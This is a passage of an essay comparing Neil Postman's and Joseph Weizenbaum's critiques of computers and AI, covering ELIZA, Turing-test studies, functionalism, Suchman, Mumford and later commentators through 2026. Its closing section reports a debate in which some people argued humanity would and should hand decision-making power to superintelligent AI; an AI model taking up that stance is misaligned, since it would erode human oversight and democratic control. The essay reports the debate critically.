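ELIZA clearly failed Turing's test, so the test was not as easy to pass as Postman said. Its 23% score is also hard to compare with how it would have done in the 1960s. Many participants who picked ELIZA as the human thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, an expectation they must have formed from more recent chatbots. Ability alone evidently does not make a machine seem human, since ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable program that was told only to convince the interrogator it was human.

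The study supports Postman's suspicion about what the test measures. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested the witnesses' knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". People can therefore accept that the models passed and still deny that the models think. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes some people who infer intelligence from a pass, some who accept the pass but reject the inference, and some who deny that any language model has passed.

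### The functionalist reply

Postman's opponents in this argument are mostly functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects. On their view, worry is a state that threats bring on, that keeps a person's attention on those threats, and that leads the person to ask questions and lose sleep. If a state in a machine had the same causes and effects, a functionalist would say that the machine was worrying, whether it was made of cells or silicon.

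Postman treats this as the view that belief is nothing but outward behaviour, but functionalists also care about what goes on inside. ELIZA and a good therapist may both ask about a patient's mother, but only the therapist can draw a conclusion from the answer, connect it with something the patient said about a sister, and revise her view of the case. So a functionalist can deny, without mentioning feelings or biology, that ELIZA understood its question. Postman almost concedes the point when he says that some therapists ask the question inattentively and are then "acting like a machine". A patient would presumably notice the inattention from what the therapist did with the answer.

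Postman has a good answer about feelings. A system that has learned from other people's words can talk about feelings whether or not it has any. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. They suggest that models can easily imitate such answers because their training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. The people who wrote that text had usually felt something, but a model can reproduce their sentences because they wrote them down.

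The biologist Richard Dawkins drew the opposite conclusion in May 2026, after long conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. He asked what it was like to be Claude, and was impressed that Claude recognized his allusion to Thomas Nagel's famous paper on what it is like to be a bat. Claude's comments on the novel he was writing impressed him even more, and he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, points out that Nagel's paper was no doubt in the text from which Claude had learned. This makes Dawkins's evidence much weaker, but it doesn't show that he was wrong, since children also learn the words for feelings from other people.

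Postman's argument is weaker in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. AI agents found the proof, and a computer checked it. A person would need to understand the equations very well to find such a proof, but a proof checker tests each step by rule and would pass the same proof whether or not its author understood it. The result leaves open whether the agents understood anything in Postman's sense. If they did not, then finding the proof did not require such understanding, and it is less clear why its absence should matter for work of this kind.

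### Suchman's case that the difference persists

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who spent twenty years at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, distinguishes people from machines without appealing to private feelings. In *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026), she returns to ELIZA and argues that the differences that matter have persisted through large changes in technology. In her view, computers lack people's capacity to make sense of things together as they go along, in an open world whose events nobody has listed in advance.

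Suppose two people agree to meet at "the entrance" of a station, then find that it has three entrances. They can look around, phone each other, describe what they see and settle on a new meaning for the word. A computer has access only to the part of the situation that reaches it as digital input, and Suchman holds that the human ability to work out meaning in this way cannot be reduced to such input.

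Other people can observe how two speakers repair a misunderstanding, so Suchman's claim is easier to examine than Postman's claim about inner experience. Jones and Bergen's experiments hardly test Suchman's claim, because typed chat removes the shared surroundings for human and machine alike. But future evidence could challenge her claim, whereas no machine's performance could count against Postman's. If machines with cameras and bodies came to repair misunderstandings as well as people do, she would have to show that something was still missing.

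Suchman also wants readers to look at the people and economic interests responsible for what computers do. Here she is closer to Weizenbaum, who worried less about whether a program had a mind than about who had put it to use.

### "Cannot" and "ought not"

Suppose a program helped as many patients as a good human therapist. Postman could still say that it understood none of them, but that would not mean patients should avoid it. A pocket calculator understands nothing either, and nobody objects to using one. To conclude that machines should not do certain tasks, Postman would have to add that those tasks require understanding, a premise his argument against artificial intelligence does not include.

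Weizenbaum says that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom. He also has objections that would apply even if a therapy program worked well. If therapy by machine teaches patients to see themselves as machines, a better program would do more harm because more patients would use it. And if the program gave a patient disastrous advice, someone would still have to answer for it. Neither objection assumes that computers are incapable, so the AI results of 2026 do not refute them.

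The two critics' positions partly overlap, however, because Weizenbaum's permanent ban also relies on a claim about what machines cannot be: he holds that their intelligence is alien to ours. A machine that really understood people would undermine that claim along with Postman's. Weizenbaum's question about responsibility would remain. A judge is answerable for a sentence partly because other people can question her, overrule her and remove her from office, and a machine would not acquire that position in society just by understanding the defendant.

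### Lewis Mumford and the duty to refuse

Postman and Weizenbaum both belonged to an older tradition that worried about mechanical pictures of human life, so Postman did not need to learn that worry from Weizenbaum. One of the tradition's leading American figures was Lewis Mumford (1895–1990), who wrote about cities and technology. In *The Myth of the Machine*, Mumford described the "Megamachine", a vast social order that uses human beings as parts and remakes the world in its own mechanical image. He thought the computer was central to it.

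Mumford read the whole manuscript of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, and Weizenbaum thanked him in the book as "that grand old man". Weizenbaum's letters to Mumford survive, but Mumford's replies do not. In March 1976 Weizenbaum wrote to him that McCarthy had accused Weizenbaum of learning his writing style from Mumford, and was puzzled when the accusation pleased him. At a conference soon afterwards, Weizenbaum defended Mumford when the historian Melvin Kranzberg named him among the "enemies of technology".

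In 1972 Weizenbaum used Mumford's idea of the myth of the machine to argue that technological metaphors pervade our thinking so much that we have "abdicated to technology the very duty to formulate questions". This is close to Postman's remark in Stuttgart that the computer cannot tell us which questions are worth asking. In *Technopoly*, Postman names Mumford first among his predecessors, and both he and Weizenbaum also name the French thinker Jacques Ellul. These lists do not prove who borrowed from whom, but shared sources could also explain similarities that Postman never credits to Weizenbaum, such as their dislike of people who imitate machines. In a 1977 newspaper article, Weizenbaum suggested that people who behave like computers may be more dangerous than programs that imitate people. Postman complained that Technopoly depends on our believing that we are at our best when we act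 like machines.

Mumford persuaded Weizenbaum that it sometimes matters when a member of the scientific establishment says what humanists "have been shouting for ages". Weizenbaum therefore wrote as an insider and addressed much of his criticism to colleagues. In 1965, before he published ELIZA, he told a symposium that computer professionals must learn to say "I will not do this". Postman did not write programs, so he could not make that refusal himself, and he treated his distance from the field as an advantage. *Technopoly* opens with Plato's story of King Thamus, who tells the inventor of writing that inventors are not the best judges of what their inventions will do to the people who use them. Weizenbaum is an awkward exception, since he judged ELIZA more harshly than most of its admirers did.

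Postman also takes from the story the lesson that once a culture admits a technology, "it plays out its hand". Weizenbaum distrusted such talk. In his book he called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who believe it no longer feel responsible. Postman does think a culture can refuse a technology, or at least admit it with its eyes open. But his lesson gives engineers already working on an admitted technology little reason to think that refusing could make a difference, and Weizenbaum wrote largely to persuade such engineers that it could.

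## How later writers have paired the two critics, 1995 to 2026

Postman praised Weizenbaum in 1990 and 1992, but most writers who have since revived one critic's work don't mention the other, even when they ask a question he asked. The clearest exception is the journalist Matt Pearce, who first learned of ELIZA from *Technopoly* and returned to the book in 2026.

### Computers and print

An early dispute over *Technopoly* concerned literacy. Nancy Kaplan's *What Neil Postman has to say* (1995) printed long extracts from the book to accompany her essay "E-literacies" in *Computer-Mediated Communication Magazine*. None of the extracts mentions Weizenbaum. Kaplan wanted Postman to speak for himself and interrupted him only once. Postman had argued that the computer is "almost all process" because there are great writers, painters and musicians but no "great computerers". Kaplan replied that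 there are no great "pencilers" or "brushers" either.

She is right about the comparison. We name artists after what they make, whatever tool they use. If someone had written a great novel on a word processor, Postman would have called that person a great writer, so nobody could have become a "great computerer" by making a masterpiece.

Postman has a better argument a few lines later. He grants that there are great programs and great programmers, but says their greatness lies in simulating something people do or in making calculation faster and larger. He claims that "for the moment" the computer mostly moves information around and adds little substance of its own. Kaplan's joke has no bearing on this claim, but a good work of art that only a computer could make possible would count against it. Candidates already existed, such as Michael Joyce's *afternoon, a story*, written in the late 1980s,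 in which readers choose their own path through linked passages.

Kaplan's extracts also show that Postman did more than defend books against screens. He thought schools had kept a truce for four hundred years between speech, which encourages group learning, and print, which encourages private study. He feared that classroom computers would break the truce in print's favour by promoting "private learning and individual problem-solving". He suggested that the pupils who fail in a print-based school might count as successes in fifty years.

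Print came up again in 2008, this time as an objection to Weizenbaum. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology and culture, paid tribute to Weizenbaum in *Eliza's World* (2008), a few weeks after his death. Carr does not name Postman, but he reads Weizenbaum much as Postman had. He says Weizenbaum's book argues, essentially, that computers impose a mechanistic point of view on their users. That is accurate, but it leaves out Weizenbaum's argument that people should keep some tasks from computers.

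Carr quotes Weizenbaum on dependence. Once an organisation has built computers into its structure, Weizenbaum wrote, it cannot remove them without wrecking the structure, so bringing them into some human activities "may constitute an irreversible commitment". Kevin Kelly, of *Wired* magazine, replied by replacing "computer" with "printing" throughout the passage, which still read well. Printing had also become indispensable and displaced an older way of thinking, and Kelly believed that people were better off for it. He concluded that such features are not in themselves reasons to worry, and that the history of printing even makes them "reasons to celebrate".

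Kelly is right that a change can be permanent without being harmful. But the passage supports a more modest conclusion, that people should think carefully before making a commitment they cannot undo. Kelly knew how printing had turned out, which nobody knew in 1500. Postman did not object to the comparison itself. He wrote that fifty years after the invention of the press "we had a different Europe", and he counted both gains and losses.

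Kelly's substitution also fails on the part of the book that Carr left out. Replacing "computers" with "printing presses" in "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom" produces a needless warning, because presses do not sentence defendants or treat patients.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who also replied to Carr, thought computers make it easier for people to lie to themselves, as he believed Wall Street traders had done. He wanted every computer science student to be trained in "Weizenbaumian skepticism", much as medical researchers learn to use control groups and double-blind trials.

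Carr went on to write *The Shallows* (2010), about the internet's effects on reading and memory. According to LitCharts' *The Shallows*, the tenth chapter opens with the story of Weizenbaum and ELIZA. Rob Lucas, in *The Critical Net Critic*, identifies Postman as a predecessor, tracing Carr's worry about the fate of the book to Mumford, Marshall McLuhan and Postman. A blogger at inkdroid, writing in *The Shallows* (2024), had known of ELIZA but learned from Carr that it had led Weizenbaum to criticise artificial intelligence.

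### Postman's word for Weizenbaum's question

The computer scientist Cal Newport drew on Postman in his December 2023 New Yorker essay, *It's Time to Dismantle the Technopoly*, but did not name Weizenbaum. The essay begins with Newport's 2016 *New York Times* article advising people to quit social media for the sake of their careers. Two weeks after that article, the newspaper published a point-by-point reply by a social media director at a job site. Newport took the reaction as a sign of technopoly, which in Postman's account makes alternatives to itself "invisible and therefore irrelevant".

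The example fits Postman's theory badly. A newspaper that prints a rebuttal draws more attention to the idea it rebuts, and nobody would have argued against the alternative if it had been invisible.

Newport summarises Postman's three kinds of culture accurately, then argues that the third, technopoly, is weakening. In *Standing Up to Technology*, a post about the essay, he writes that "the age of technopoly seems to be ending". His evidence includes the US Surgeon General's suggestion that children should perhaps stay off social media altogether, and a contract in which Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI. He calls the new attitude "techno-selectionism". Its supporters welcome invention in general but feel free to reject particular products or block their use in some settings. Newport admits that they can choose badly, and gives vaccine hesitancy as an example.

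Newport ends with Postman's remark that once a culture admits a technology "it plays out its hand", and adds that "our eyes are finally open". But Postman was talking about the moment when a culture admits a technology, and by 2023 most American adults had used social media for years. If Postman was right, the selection Newport proposes comes too late. If screenwriters can bargain AI back out of part of their work, then people can still restrict a technology after admitting it, and Postman was too pessimistic. Newport's proposal depends on people being able to do this.

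Newport describes the screenwriters as holding that they have no obligation to automate part of a script just because it is technically possible. Weizenbaum made the same point about the step from "can" to "ought". Newport's "utilitarian" test for what to refuse is whether a tool clearly does net harm. Weizenbaum might have given him a different test. Front Porch Republic quotes Weizenbaum's proposal to rule out computer systems as substitutes for any human function that involves "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

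The two tests lead to different conclusions about therapy. Front Porch Republic cites a 2022 study in which 55% of the sample preferred "AI-based therapy". If those people also got better, Newport would have little reason to object, unless it caused harm elsewhere. Weizenbaum would object anyway and ask whether preferring a machine helps people in an already machine-like world. His test is easier to apply in advance because it doesn't depend on results, but it would also rule out a program that helped patients who had no other therapist.

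### Pearce's pairing

Pearce draws on both men in an essay that was in circulation by 24 June 2026, when the blog (Roughly) Daily excerpted it in a post titled *The clearest way to see through a culture is to attend to*. He opens with ELIZA and says we can learn almost everything we need to know about AI hype from people's reactions to it. He takes from Weizenbaum the observation that people quickly become attached to a simple program, and from Postman a history of how societies have coped with new ways of spreading information.

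Pearce also repeats a mistake from Postman's *Technopoly*, almost word for word, when he writes that ELIZA's users "refused to believe that they were talking to a mere machine". His next example, the secretary, contradicts this, because she had watched Weizenbaum build the program for months. Pearce then quotes Weizenbaum's book on the "powerful delusional thinking" that ELIZA could cause, and links it to recent reports of AI psychosis. Weizenbaum gave no support for that claim, so it is not evidence for the recent cases, though they may be real.

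Pearce's account of Postman is mostly sound, but it blurs the distinction between technocracy and Technopoly. Pearce introduces Postman's view of the United States with a passage in which tools "attack the culture" and tradition has to fight for its life. That passage describes a technocracy, but Postman thought the United States had become a Technopoly.

The most useful thing Pearce takes from *Technopoly* is an argument about speed. Postman claimed that no important new information technology appeared between the early seventeenth century and the mid-nineteenth-century telegraph. Western societies therefore had more than two hundred years to adjust to print, and they developed schools and representative government in that time. Pearce contrasts this with the last three decades, which have brought the open web, social media, short videos and chatbots. Postman overstated the gap somewhat,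 since *The Times* of London began printing by steam in 1814 and could then produce far more copies an hour, but the contrast in pace is hard to deny. It also adds to Weizenbaum's point about irreversible commitments, because people have less time to judge each one before the next arrives.

Pearce calls *Technopoly* a work of "technoconservatism". The critic Rob Horning responded in *The postman always rings twice* by reposting one of his older essays, which is much harsher about Postman and does not mention Weizenbaum. Horning uses the word "criti-hype", coined by Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, for criticism that accepts a company's extravagant claims and turns them into warnings. He thinks Postman belongs to an older version of this tradition. In his view, Postman describes technologies as irresistible and says too little about who builds them and who profits, so resistance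 becomes a matter of personal discipline. Horning's best evidence is Postman's statement that "Americans will not shut down any part of their technological apparatus". Horning wants people to set limits together, through politics.

The charge is partly unfair. Horning quotes five principles from a later lecture by Postman, including one that says every technology has winners and losers, and that the winners try to persuade the losers that they have won too. That is a claim about power, although Postman doesn't develop it much.

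The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes Weizenbaum's argument that computers arrived just in time "to entrench and stabilize social and political structures" that people might otherwise have rebuilt or allowed to collapse. In old age he spoke of resisting "the greed of global capitalism". In a 2023 essay excerpted that year in Longreads' *A Certain Danger Lurks There*, Ben Tarnoff says that Weizenbaum regarded the computer revolution as a counter-revolution.

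Pearce's label therefore does not fit Weizenbaum. Postman feared that technology was dissolving institutions worth keeping, while Weizenbaum complained that computers had preserved institutions that might have deserved to fall. Postman quoted him on the missing computer revolution without pointing out this difference. But Horning's complaint about personal discipline applies to both men. Weizenbaum hoped his readers would find a "simple kind of courage", which he thought people need most when facing petty fears about their careers. An engineer who refuses a project alone may be replaced by someone who accepts it, and Weizenbaum's appeal to courage does not solve that problem.

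### Weizenbaum's anniversary year

People were already citing Postman often in discussions of AI by early 2025, when Julian Girdham revisited *Technopoly* in *Neil Postman's 'Technopoly'*. Renewed interest in Weizenbaum peaked a year later, with the sixtieth anniversary of ELIZA and the fiftieth of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, but it has mostly left Postman out.

In January 2026 Francine Uenuma told Weizenbaum's story in *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, an article in Smithsonian Magazine. Postman does not appear in it or in The New Republic's earlier article. Unlike Carr, Uenuma gives a central place to Weizenbaum's argument that computers ought not to do certain things, "independent of whether computers can be made to do them". But like Weizenbaum himself, she does not distinguish his permanent ban from his conditional one. She says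 he believed machines could never replace human judgment, but supports this with his "not now" sentence about wisdom.

Uenuma's article in Smithsonian Magazine also reports that Weizenbaum, in the last months of his life, told a 2008 panel that nobody could understand the programs on which everyday life depended, because people had lost the information about how they were made. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher whom Weizenbaum influenced, asks how anyone can rely on a program that nobody understands. The article thus connects Weizenbaum with an engineering problem as well as a moral one, though better documentation would help only with programs that their makers understood.

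The main anniversary book, *Inventing ELIZA*, has eight authors. It prints the recovered source code and follows the program's development from 1965 to 1968, according to Killscreen's *James Gleick Reviews Inventing ELIZA in the New York Review* (2026). In a statement about the book (*Inventing ELIZA*, 2025), Berry, Ciston and colleagues argue that ELIZA was a sophisticated platform whose design inspired Weizenbaum's later criticism of AI. In the more familiar account, users' reactions changed his mind. The two accounts can both be true, but Weizenbaum himself stressed the reactions. Gleick highlights the book's question of how far designers should give machines the power to influence users. He reviews the book together with *Artificial Intimacy* by Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines. Turkle is a natural pairing for a book about a chatbot, perhaps more so than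 Postman, who wrote about whole cultures.

In November 2026 Michael Hiltzik wrote a *Los Angeles Times* column about Weizenbaum and a new book by Janet Murray, who also wrote the foreword to *Inventing ELIZA*. MIT News' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966* summarises the column. Hiltzik thinks Weizenbaum's alarm matters more today because "the power of the technological elite is so much greater now". Neither this summary nor Killscreen's article mentions Postman. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin held a lecture series called "60 years of ELIZA, 50 years of computer criticism". The historian W. Patrick McCray contributed *Power, Corruption, and Lies*, whose subtitle refers to Weizenbaum and "the Myth of 'Thinking Machines'". The series title dates computer criticism from Weizenbaum's book, which is generous to him, given how much he owed to Mumford.

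### The dispute of November 2026

Six days after Hiltzik's column, the leaders of the AI industry were arguing about Weizenbaum's question, whether or not they had him in mind. Axios reported on 25 November 2026, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Weizenbaum would not have found that distinction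 sufficient, because sentencing a prisoner and treating a patient are also tasks. Driving is an easy case because the passengers have already chosen where to go and all want to arrive safely. Allocating hospital beds is a task too, but people disagree about whose need should come first.
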